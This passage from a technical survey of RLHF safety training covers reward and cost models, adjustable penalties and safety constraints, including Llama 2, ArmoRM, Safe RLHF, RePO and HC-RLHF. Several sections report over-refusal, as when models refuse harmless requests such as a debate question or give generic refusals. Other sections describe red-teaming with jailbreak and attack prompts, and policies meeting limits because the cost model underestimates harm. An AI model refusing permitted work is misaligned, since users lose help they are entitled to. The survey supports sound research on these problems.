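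Human raters also tested the finished chat models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. The 34-billion-parameter version gave unsafe responses to 4.45% of them. Falcon, another openly released model, gave unsafe responses to 3.88%, but its answers were often less helpful and only a sentence or two long. The Llama figure reflects all of Meta's safety training, including written examples of safe answers and repeated red-teaming, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the two reward models. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes went too far and that users might find the model overly cautious.

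### Later uses of separate models

Several later projects kept separate scores and chose between them by type of prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 comparisons and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The developers assigned each general query to either the helpfulness or the safety set. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) likewise recommends a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones, instead of one preference reward for all prompts. In these designs, assigning a prompt to the wrong category has the same effect as a wrong tag in Llama 2.

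Separate models can also differ in size. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the helpfulness model has 70 billion parameters and the safety model has 8 billion. The safety model learned from comparisons that expert annotators made on adversarial prompts.

The time and memory that extra reward models add to training depend on their size relative to the policy. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, the 2023 paper that rewarded each sentence for its change in toxicity, also used three separate reward models to train a policy to answer factual questions. The models scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Because all three were small text classifiers, training took only about 1% longer than with one preference reward, though it needed more memory. Each had a narrower task than a general preference model. The completeness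 model ranked 70.9% of its test pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for a preference model that judged overall quality.

This experiment shows how separate rewards interact when a developer adds them with fixed weights, although none of its three rewards measured harm. The researchers used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, then varied only the relevance weight. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers less relevant and 46% longer. The share of sentences that the accuracy model accepted also rose from 76% to 86%, although the accuracy weight stayed the same. Longer answers drew more on the source passages and so contained fewer invented claims.

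Removing a reward model had a larger effect. Without the accuracy model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made up many facts. The share of sentences scored as accurate fell from 83% to 64%, while relevance rose. Neither of the other rewards protected accuracy. Likewise, if a developer adds a harm score to several other rewards, changing any of the weights will probably change how much harm the policy produces.

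### Several heads on one model

Attaching several reward heads to one model produces several scores with less compute than running separate models. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe one such model, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It has 19 heads on a single eight-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3. One head scores safety, and others score qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and code style.

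The shared model had already been trained as an ordinary reward model with a single score. For each prompt and response, it produces a long list of numbers that represents the text. Each head multiplies every number in the list by a weight of its own and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues left the shared model unchanged and fitted only the heads, minimising

loss = sum over heads of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

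The researchers took the ratings from eight datasets and converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1. No response had ratings for all 19 qualities, so they computed the loss only on the ratings each response had. They trained the safety head on about 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of responses labelled safe (1) or unsafe (0).

ArmoRM combines the heads with a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt as input and gives each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response and very little when a user wants help with mathematics. They trained the gating network on about a million comparisons to make the combined score predict which response people or AI judges had preferred.

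A simplified gate with only two heads shows how this relates to a penalty weight. If g is the weight on safety, then

reward = g × safety score + (1 − g) × helpfulness score

In the three-answer example, the partial answer has the highest reward when g is between 0.33 and 0.88. These limits correspond to the earlier penalty weights of 0.5 and 7.5, because the penalty weight equals g ÷ (1 − g). The gate can therefore be understood as a penalty weight that varies with the prompt. Llama 2's tag corresponds to g = 1, and an untagged response above the threshold corresponds to g = 0, but a gate can also take values in between, including those that give the partial answer the highest reward.

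But the gate's only input is the prompt, so if an ordinary prompt receives a low safety weight and the policy gives a dangerous answer, the weight stays low. Llama 2's threshold applies to the response, so it could catch this case. The gate is also trained only to predict preferences, which doesn't require the safety weight to be large enough to stop a policy from producing harmful answers.

Sharing one model reduces the computation needed for training and scoring. Wang and colleagues computed the shared model's feature vectors once, saved them, and fitted all 19 heads on a CPU. The gate needed one GPU. In reinforcement learning, the shared model would process each response once to produce every score, while two separate models of the same size would take roughly twice the computation.

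Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They compared ArmoRM with the single-score model they had built it on.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Difficult chat | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |

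The safety score was higher than the 91.5 scored by a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Since the shared model never changed, its representation of the text must already have contained much of the information needed for these judgements. However, part of the gain may come from the gate's extra comparisons rather than the separate heads. The experiment also tested ArmoRM only on ranking fixed pairs and did not train a policy against it.

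### Errors that the heads share

Heads on one model also share its weaknesses. If the model represents a veiled threat and a polite remark in nearly the same way, no head can give them very different scores. ArmoRM gives direct evidence of a shared error. Most of its heads gave higher scores to longer responses, so combining them with positive weights would have rewarded length whatever the gate chose. Wang and colleagues corrected each head by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

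corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

They chose a separate λ for each head so that its corrected scores no longer correlated with verbosity on one reference dataset. The method works only for errors that developers know about and have a score for. The correction could also be too weak or too strong if a policy produces text unlike the reference dataset.

Separate models do not guarantee independent errors either. Llama 2's two reward models both started from Meta's chat models and were trained on overlapping data, so an error in the chat model could have passed to both reward models and to the policy. Making the errors independent would require different starting models or different data, and either would make training more expensive.

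No known study, including work from 2025 and 2026, directly compares shared heads with separate models. Two recent projects address a narrower question, whether several heads work better than one on the same underlying model. *ENCORE* (2025) gives each safety rule its own head and uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to give more weight to the more reliable rules. It compares this design with a single-score model, with both built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

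*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares reward models for reinforcement learning on a model that handles both images and text. One reward model had a single head, while another had separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus a third that learned to combine them after the first two were fixed. The policy trained with the single head gave the same generic refusals to harmful and legitimate requests. This is evidence for scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but the separate heads still shared one model, so the result does not show whether two models would have done better.

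## Safe RLHF and the adjustable penalty (2023)

Dai and colleagues at Peking University published Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback) in October 2023. Their method adjusts the weight of the harm penalty during training, whereas the Sparrow and Llama 2 teams decided how to balance helpfulness and harm before training began. The developers using Safe RLHF set a limit on harm, and the weight rises while the policy exceeds that limit and falls once the policy complies. The idea comes from safe reinforcement learning, a field that studies how a program can pursue a reward while keeping some unwanted quantity below a limit.

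### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Each annotator first labelled a response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. These include violence, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, along with vaguer ones such as controversial topics and politics. The annotator then compared two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to the serial-killer question could therefore be judged more helpful and still be labelled unsafe.

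The annotation team warned that workers might struggle to judge the two qualities separately, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time.

To test whether separate judgements were more reliable, the researchers had workers compare the first round's responses again and give a single overall preference. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers checked a tenth of the labels, and their agreement with workers fell from at least 90% on separate labels to below 80% on single ones. The 90% figure is partly due to a rule that the researchers accepted only batches that reached it. This rule did not affect the measure of agreement among workers, but the gain there was modest,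 and workers still disagreed on about a third of the separate comparisons.

### How the cost model turns a ranking into a boundary

Safe RLHF scores harm with a cost model. The cost it assigns should be positive for unsafe responses, negative for safe ones, and higher for more harmful ones. Both the cost model and the helpfulness model began as copies of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta.

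For each pair of responses, the cost model's loss has three terms:

loss = −ln σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − ln σ(s(worse) × C(worse)) − ln σ(s(better) × C(better))

Here C is the cost, "worse" is the response that annotators ranked as more harmful, and σ is the same function as in Llama 2's comparison loss. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss, which pushes the worse response's cost above the other's. The second and third terms push each response's cost above zero if it is unsafe and below zero if it is safe.

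Suppose the worse response is unsafe and has a cost of 1.5, while the better one is safe and has a cost of −0.5. The comparison term is 0.13 and the label terms are 0.20 for the unsafe response and 0.47 for the safe one, for a total of 0.80. If the model adds 3 to both costs, the comparison term stays at 0.13 because the gap is still 2, but the safe response now has a cost of 2.5, which raises its label term to 2.58 and the total to 2.72. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which comparisons alone cannot determine. If both responses are working bomb designs, the label terms push both costs above zero, and the comparison term still ranks one above the other.

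Dai and colleagues show that the label terms can also be read as comparisons. They imagine a response exactly on the line between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a real response with cost C is more harmful than this imagined one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). An unsafe label means that the real response was judged more harmful than the imagined one, and a safe label means that it was judged less harmful.

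The researchers also trained a model on the first round's comparisons without the label terms. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could usefully separate them. With the label terms, the first-round cost model ranked 74.47% of pairs correctly and matched 95.62% of the labels. Learning the labels seems to have improved the ranking as well.

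Accuracy on safety labels was lower in the next two rounds, as the policy became safer and researchers added prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses. The last column below gives the share of responses in the labelled pairs that were unsafe, calculated from the numbers of pairs with two, one or no safe responses.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy on safety labels | Unsafe share in labelled pairs |
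|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% | 51% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% | 30% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% | 11% |
| Unified (all rounds) | 70.44% | 85.83% | – |

If the third round's test data had the same mix as its labelled pairs, a model that classified every response as safe would have scored 89%, more than the cost model did. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the later cost models recognised the harmful responses that remained. For evaluation, the researchers used the unified model, which was trained and tested on a balanced sample from all three rounds.

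### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

The original goal was to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every response that a policy could produce. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced it with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The developers choose d. If d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower, on the safe side of zero. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, and a positive d leaves a margin against this. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint. They set it to 0 in the first round and 3 in the second and third.

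To train a policy under this limit, they used the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising one quantity while another has to stay within a limit. It combines the two into one expression:

−(average helpfulness) + λ × (average cost + d)

Training adjusts the policy to minimize this expression and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ, which must be zero or greater, to maximize it. The multiplier acts as the penalty weight. When the policy exceeds the limit, the second bracket is positive, so maximizing the expression raises λ and increases the penalty for harm. When the policy is within the limit, the bracket is negative, so maximizing the expression lowers λ and weakens the penalty.

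### How training updates the multiplier

In practice, training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy generates responses, the two scoring models score them, and PPO updates the policy with the reward

(helpfulness − λ × cost) ÷ (1 + λ)

minus a KL penalty with β = 0.1. The division by 1 + λ keeps the reward from growing with the multiplier. At λ = 1, helpfulness and cost each have a weight of one half. At λ = 9, helpfulness has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9. The weight on cost can therefore never exceed 1, however large λ becomes. Beyond a certain point, raising the multiplier mostly reduces the influence of helpfulness instead of making the penalty harsher relative to the KL term.

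The multiplier's own update is

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost + d)

where α is a step size and the average cost is a moving average of recent scores. This is the same as multiplying λ by e^[α × λ × (average cost + d)]. The table applies the formula to invented average costs, using the values of α and d from the first two rounds.

| Settings | λ before | Average cost | Average cost + d | λ after |
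|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (α = 0.01, d = 0) | 1.000 | 2 | 2 | 1.020 |
| Round 1, next step | 1.020 | 2 | 2 | 1.041 |
| Round 1, later | 5.000 | −3 | −3 | 4.304 |
| Round 2 (α = 0.04, d = 3) | 0.500 | −1 | 2 | 0.520 |

The second-round case raises the penalty even though the average response is on the safe side of zero, because the limit is now −3.

Because λ also appears in the exponent, the multiplier changes faster when it is larger. If the average cost stayed at 2 under the first-round settings, λ would take about 25 steps to go from 1 to 2 but only about 15 more to reach 5. At λ = 0.1 with an excess of 2, one step raises it only to 0.1002.

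*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement-learning library OmniSafe, gives the more common rule, which adds the step size times the excess to the multiplier and keeps the result from falling below zero. With a step size of 0.01, this rule would raise the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.12 in the same situation. Under Dai and colleagues' formula, the multiplier responds rapidly to changes in harm only while it is fairly large, although they write that it rapidly reflects any change. A policy that turned harmful again after a long safe period would therefore receive a weak penalty at first.

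The earlier fixed-weight example shows how the limit d determines the outcome. Suppose the refusal, partial answer and harmful answer have costs of −3.9, −2.2 and 2.2, the raw classifier scores that correspond to harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90. With helpfulness scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.0, the partial answer has the highest reward when the multiplier λ is between 0.09 and 0.35. If λ starts at 1, the policy moves towards refusals. Their average cost is far below the limit of d = 0, so λ falls. It keeps falling even after partial answers become the best choice, because their cost of −2.2 is also below the limit. Near 0.09, harmful answers begin to appear. Without the KL penalty, λ would settle when half the answers are partial and half are harmful, because their costs then average to zero.

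With d = 3, the multiplier settles near 0.35 instead, and the policy gives the partial answer 53% of the time and refuses the rest of the time. With an adjustable multiplier, developers do not have to search for a penalty weight, but they still have to choose a limit. A poor limit can produce harmful answers or needless refusals, just as a poor weight can.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They applied Safe RLHF three times and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Each round used new responses from the latest model, new labels and new scoring models. As the model learned to handle the original dangerous prompts safely, the researchers wrote attack prompts and added 464 in the second round and 636 in the third.

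Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, also compared the models in pairs. The researchers converted the results into scores on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about 10 of every 11 comparisons.

| Beaver-v3's Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Human judges | GPT-4 |
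|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 363.86 | 244.91 |
| Harmlessness | 237.98 | 268.31 |

According to the human judges, Beaver-v3 would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. This model could therefore be trained against harm without becoming less helpful. But Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, because it had been trained to follow instructions on a fairly small dataset and had no safety training. A model that was already helpful and mostly safe would have had less room to improve on both.

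These gains come from the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the adjustable penalty contributed. Besides the new labels and attacks, the researchers changed the limit, the multiplier's step size and the strength of an extra training term that made the policy keep imitating Alpaca's original examples. They also used the unified scoring models and a small human evaluation to compare checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different steps) and pick one that had trained enough without being over-optimised.

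The evaluation prompts covered the 14 harm categories, public datasets and a held-out tenth of the researchers' attacks, so some of the test closely resembled the training data. The reported results also do not include a refusal rate on harmless requests that look dangerous, the kind Llama 2 wrongly refused most often.

Individual responses show both progress and possible over-refusal. When a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined, then recommended easily concealed weapons, then declined again. Beaver-v3 gave no such advice. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed several, while Beaver-v3 refused. The researchers count Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack, but a student preparing for a debate could ask the same question.

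In a single round, training took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs, while annotation took about two weeks and quality control another. The researchers spent around $70,000 on annotation and $120,000 on training equipment. Safe RLHF handled only single-turn conversations, so the experiments do not show whether the policy would stay within its limit when a user spreads a harmful request over several messages.

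### Fixed weights from 0.01 to 100

For a more direct test of the adjustable penalty, the researchers trained other policies with the reward

helpfulness − weight × cost

and kept the weight constant throughout training. They tried seven weights and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They plotted the win rates and described the outcome as follows.

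| Fixed weight | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Too weak: training over-optimised helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | Neither extreme, but smaller improvements than with Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Too strong: training over-optimised harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

This experiment is direct evidence that both kinds of failure occur in real training. It also suggests that the range of workable weights can be narrow, since a weight of 0.5 was too weak and a weight of 5 too strong. These values apply only to this pair of scoring models, because the right weight depends on the scale of their scores.

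The claim that an adjustable weight beats every fixed one is harder to assess. Once the multiplier settles, the best policy within the limit is also the best policy for a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier. With enough training and a fine enough search over weights, a fixed penalty should therefore do about as well. Perhaps the best fixed weight lay between two of those tested, such as 0.5 and 1. Changing the weight may also help during training, for example by suppressing harm early and then letting the policy become more helpful. Chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the gap, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

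Some of the damage at high weights may also have come from a KL penalty that was too weak relative to the rewards, rather than from the balance between helpfulness and harm. The formula for the fixed-weight runs does not divide by 1 + weight. If the training code did not either, a weight of 100 produced rewards about a hundred times larger than a weight of 1 did, while the KL penalty stayed the same. The high-weight policies could then have moved much further from the starting model.

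Another concern is that GPT-4's prompt for comparing harmlessness also rewards helpfulness. It instructs GPT-4 to favour responses that avoid the 14 kinds of harm, but an already safe response "has to try to bring more helpful information". A bare refusal can therefore lose to a safe and informative answer on harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Dai and colleagues printed this prompt for the Elo comparison. If GPT-4 had the same instructions when it judged the fixed-weight policies, those with strong penalties and many refusals may look less harmless than they were. The human judges' Elo scores lend some support to GPT-4's judgements in general, but they cover the Beaver models, not the seven fixed-weight policies.

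Even if a well-chosen fixed weight could match Safe RLHF, the adjustable multiplier would have a practical advantage. The search for a fixed weight took seven training runs and may still have missed the best one. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight during a single run, although the researchers did revise the multiplier's limit and step size after the first round.

### A plain classifier as the cost

The researchers also replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier and used its raw scores as the cost. This improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did when GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. They conclude that training comparisons between responses provide a direction for improvement, while safety labels provide the threshold. A classifier learns only whether a response is unsafe, so it may give similar scores to a mildly unsafe response and a very dangerous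 one. The policy then gains little by replacing very dangerous responses with mildly unsafe ones.

Dai and colleagues cite Sparrow as the precedent for using classifier scores. However, Sparrow's scorer also took the text of a rule as input, so the result does not show that the cost model would outperform Sparrow's design. Pandit and colleagues chose a classifier for their method, but they used different labels and a different penalty, so the two groups' results do not show which scorer is better in general.

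In a third experiment, the researchers kept PPO but replaced the separate labels with one overall preference. The policy was clearly more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier difficulty balancing both qualities in a single preference score, but changing the labels also removed the cost model and the multiplier, so the labels alone may not explain the result.

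### Severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF

A yes-or-no safety label doesn't distinguish a petty theft from a terrorist attack. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) added severity labels to a larger dataset from the same research group. The dataset contains 265,000 prompt-response pairs, 46% of them unsafe, and 166,800 comparisons. Annotators and AI models together assigned each unsafe pair to one or more of 19 harm categories and one of three severity levels. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the severity level.

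| Severity | Definition | Example for drugs | Share of unsafe pairs | Classifier's precision | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight, limited harm; no outside help needed | Having a very small amount for personal use | 13.5% | 52% | 47% |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, possibly death; officials or professionals must respond | Organised street dealing | 72.5% | 77% | 85% |
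| Severe | Harm to whole groups; a national or international response | International smuggling networks | 14% | 71% | 64% |

The classifier's overall accuracy on severity was 85%, but it failed to recognise 36% of severe cases as severe. It did much better at separating safe from unsafe pairs, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 94%. On the same data, Perspective API, the toxicity scorer behind the early reward designs, recognised only 11% of unsafe pairs. The new classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels as those in the test.

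Severity labels would let developers penalise worse harms more heavily, but these levels depend largely on how many people an event affects, so helping someone kill one person would usually count as moderate. A developer who made the penalty proportional to severity would have to decide whether to rank harms this way in the reward.

Ji and colleagues did not use the three levels in their own reinforcement learning, and their cost model still learned from safe and unsafe labels. But when annotators rated the safety of responses on a graded scale, their ratings correlated with the cost, and a cost of zero fell between the grades they regarded as unsafe and safe. A cost model can therefore capture some differences in severity without severity labels.

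### Later tests of the method

Ji and colleagues also repeated the comparison between separate and single preferences on models built from the first three generations of Llama. They used Safe RLHF to train policies on separate preferences and ordinary reinforcement learning to train policies on single preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained policy won against its own starting model. BeaverTails is the group's earlier dataset.

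| Starting model | Quality | Separate labels, BeaverTails | Single preference, new data | Separate labels, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 version | Helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| | Harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama 2 version | Helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3 version | Helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
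| | Harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Safe RLHF with separate labels won more often in all six comparisons on the new data, which extends the earlier result to newer models. But the advantage in harmlessness was only 0.4 percentage points for the Llama 1 version. Data quality mattered at least as much as the method, since single-preference labels on the new data beat separate labels on BeaverTails in every row. These experiments changed the labels and the training method together and did not compare an adjustable weight with fixed ones.

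*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), also from this group, extended the method to models that handle images and text. It reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than baselines that included PPO trained only for helpfulness and PPO trained only for safety. Comparisons with those two baselines show the effect of removing one signal, but provide less evidence about how to combine the two.

Pandit and colleagues compared an adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in their own method, which penalises only responses above a harm threshold. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) fell below the threshold. With a fixed weight of 30, all of them did, but many safe and potentially useful answers lost much of their helpfulness score. Because the fixed weight was at least three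 times as large as the adjustable one, the experiment shows how much a strong penalty can reduce helpfulness, but it does not show whether adjusting the weight helps.

Researchers still use the scoring models from this line of work. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its helpfulness rewards and harm costs from the group's publicly released unified models, and caps the multiplier. It tracks progress by computing the same objective on a separate batch of responses. This can show whether a training algorithm improves the score it is given, but it can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

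## Changes to the safety constraint (2024–2026)

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of the policy's responses to its training prompts. A policy can meet this limit and still give harmful answers to some of those prompts, or exceed the limit on new ones. It can also meet the limit only because the cost model underestimates harm. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed changes to address each weakness.

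The methods below all keep Safe RLHF's loop of generating responses, scoring them and updating the model. Others do not use this loop. SafeDPO (Kim, Kim and colleagues) trains the policy directly on preference data. LARA (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies a harm penalty only at inference time.

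### Penalising each harmful response

Suppose a policy answers ten prompts. Nine of the answers have an expected cost of −2 each, and the tenth has an expected cost of 10. The average is −0.8, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. If negative costs count as zero, the average is 1.0 and the policy exceeds the limit.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". They give the example of a Safe RLHF policy that answered questions about crime safely but did not warn a user that posting prank videos of the police could be harmful or illegal. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), uses the penalty

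λ × average of max(cost, 0)

This average is zero only when no response has a positive cost, so limiting it to zero restores the limit on each response's cost, which Dai and colleagues had replaced with a limit on the average cost.

In each training step, RePO divides the responses into two groups. Those with a cost of zero or less affect the policy only through their helpfulness. For the rest, RePO uses (helpfulness − λ × cost) ÷ (1 + λ). It then updates the weight:

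λ(new) = λ(old) + α × average of max(cost, 0)

With α = 0.1, the ten prompts above would raise RePO's weight λ from 1.0 to 1.1, while Safe RLHF would lower its multiplier because the average cost is negative. RePO's λ can never fall, so Peng and colleagues set a maximum.

In the earlier example with three answers, this design gives the safe partial answer the highest reward for every λ above 0.18, whereas Safe RLHF did so only for λ between 0.09 and 0.35. The refusal and the partial answer have costs of −3.9 and −2.2, so neither receives a penalty. The harmful answer has a cost of 2.2 and a helpfulness of 1.0, so its reward is 1.0 − 2.2λ, which is below the partial answer's 0.6 whenever λ exceeds 0.18.

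This advantage depends on the cost model assigning the partial answer a cost below zero. If the model assigns a harm probability of 0.60, the answer's cost is 0.41, and the refusal has the higher reward once λ exceeds about 1.5. Since λ keeps rising while any response has a positive cost, training could eventually replace the partial answer with a refusal.

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Meta's smaller Llama3.2-3B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They also tested SACPO, which trains on preference data in two stages without reinforcement learning. The table gives safety rates from the cost model on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts and from OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 500 prompts, mostly from other datasets.

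| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
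| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show that low-cost responses offset high-cost ones in practice. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet 23% of responses had a positive cost. Peng and colleagues also saw the number of unsafe responses rise during some Safe RLHF training runs that already met the limit on average cost.

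RePO produced more safe responses than any other method on both models, by either measure. Its comparison with Safe RLHF involved differences besides the new penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of the penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with the published Beaver-v1, the first and weakest of the three Beaver models. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both policies themselves but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF.

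GPT-4o's ratings also varied greatly between types of prompt. It rated 94% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's responses safe on 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but only 49% on prompts with misleading information about physical safety. SACPO's policy was rated safe more often than RePO's on controversial topics (80.5% against 67.5%). None of these tests measured over-refusal, which matters for a method whose penalty weight never falls.

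### A safety test on new prompts

Even the average harm score can exceed its limit on new prompts, because training repeatedly adjusts the policy using scores from a finite set of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this with HC-RLHF, presented in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They split the prompts into two sets, train the policy on one, and release it only if it passes a statistical safety test on the other.

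To make a pass more likely, they train against a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit the developer actually wants to meet. K is larger when the developer wants more confidence or has fewer responses to estimate the average from. Suppose the standard deviation is 10, the developer wants 90% confidence, each training step uses 64 responses, and the test set has 4,000 prompts. With the researchers' settings, K is about 0.69, so the average cost in training must be about −6.9 or lower to meet a limit of zero. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this stricter limit, as in Safe RLHF.

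The trained policy then answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. From these scores, HC-RLHF calculates an upper confidence bound, a value that the true average is unlikely to exceed:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of test prompts)

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence with a large test set. Suppose the average cost on the test set is −1, again with a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound is −0.8, so the policy passes a limit of zero. With 100 prompts, the bound is 0.3, so the method returns "No Solution Found". A policy can therefore fail because there is too little evidence that it meets the limit, and the developer may then keep the earlier model.

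The guarantee holds because a policy whose true average cost is above the limit can pass only if the upper bound falls below that average. At 90% confidence, this happens at most 10% of the time, provided the average test score is approximately normally distributed.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Llama3.2-3B and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

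| Model | Safe responses, by cost model | Further results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | All 30 trained policies met a limit of zero |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | Higher helpfulness score than Safe RLHF in 92% of pairs where both responses were safe |
| Llama3.2-3B | 99% | Higher helpfulness score than Safe RLHF in 70% of such pairs |

If the true failure rate on Qwen2-1.5B had been 10%, 30 trials without a failure would have occurred only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But the researchers did not run the same trials with Safe RLHF, so the result does not show that HC-RLHF fails less often than it does.

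A comparison on Llama3.2-3B tested Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF at five limits, with one run each. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. This is unsurprising, since Safe RLHF aims for the limit itself while HC-RLHF aims below it. Developers could also make Safe RLHF aim lower by raising d, though they would have to guess the margin they need.

GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's Llama policy more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. For harmlessness, it rated HC-RLHF's policy better in 46% and worse in 29%. The rest were ties. On these prompts at least, the stricter limit did not make the policy less helpful.

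The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not real harm. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a negative score, that answer helps the policy pass the test. The policy in the ten-prompt example would also pass, given enough test prompts, because its average cost is −0.8.

Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model in these experiments only on comparisons, without the label terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, so neither an average cost below zero nor the "safe" percentages in the table above reliably indicate whether responses are safe.

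Chittepu and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Users who look for ways around a model's safety training will make that assumption false.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

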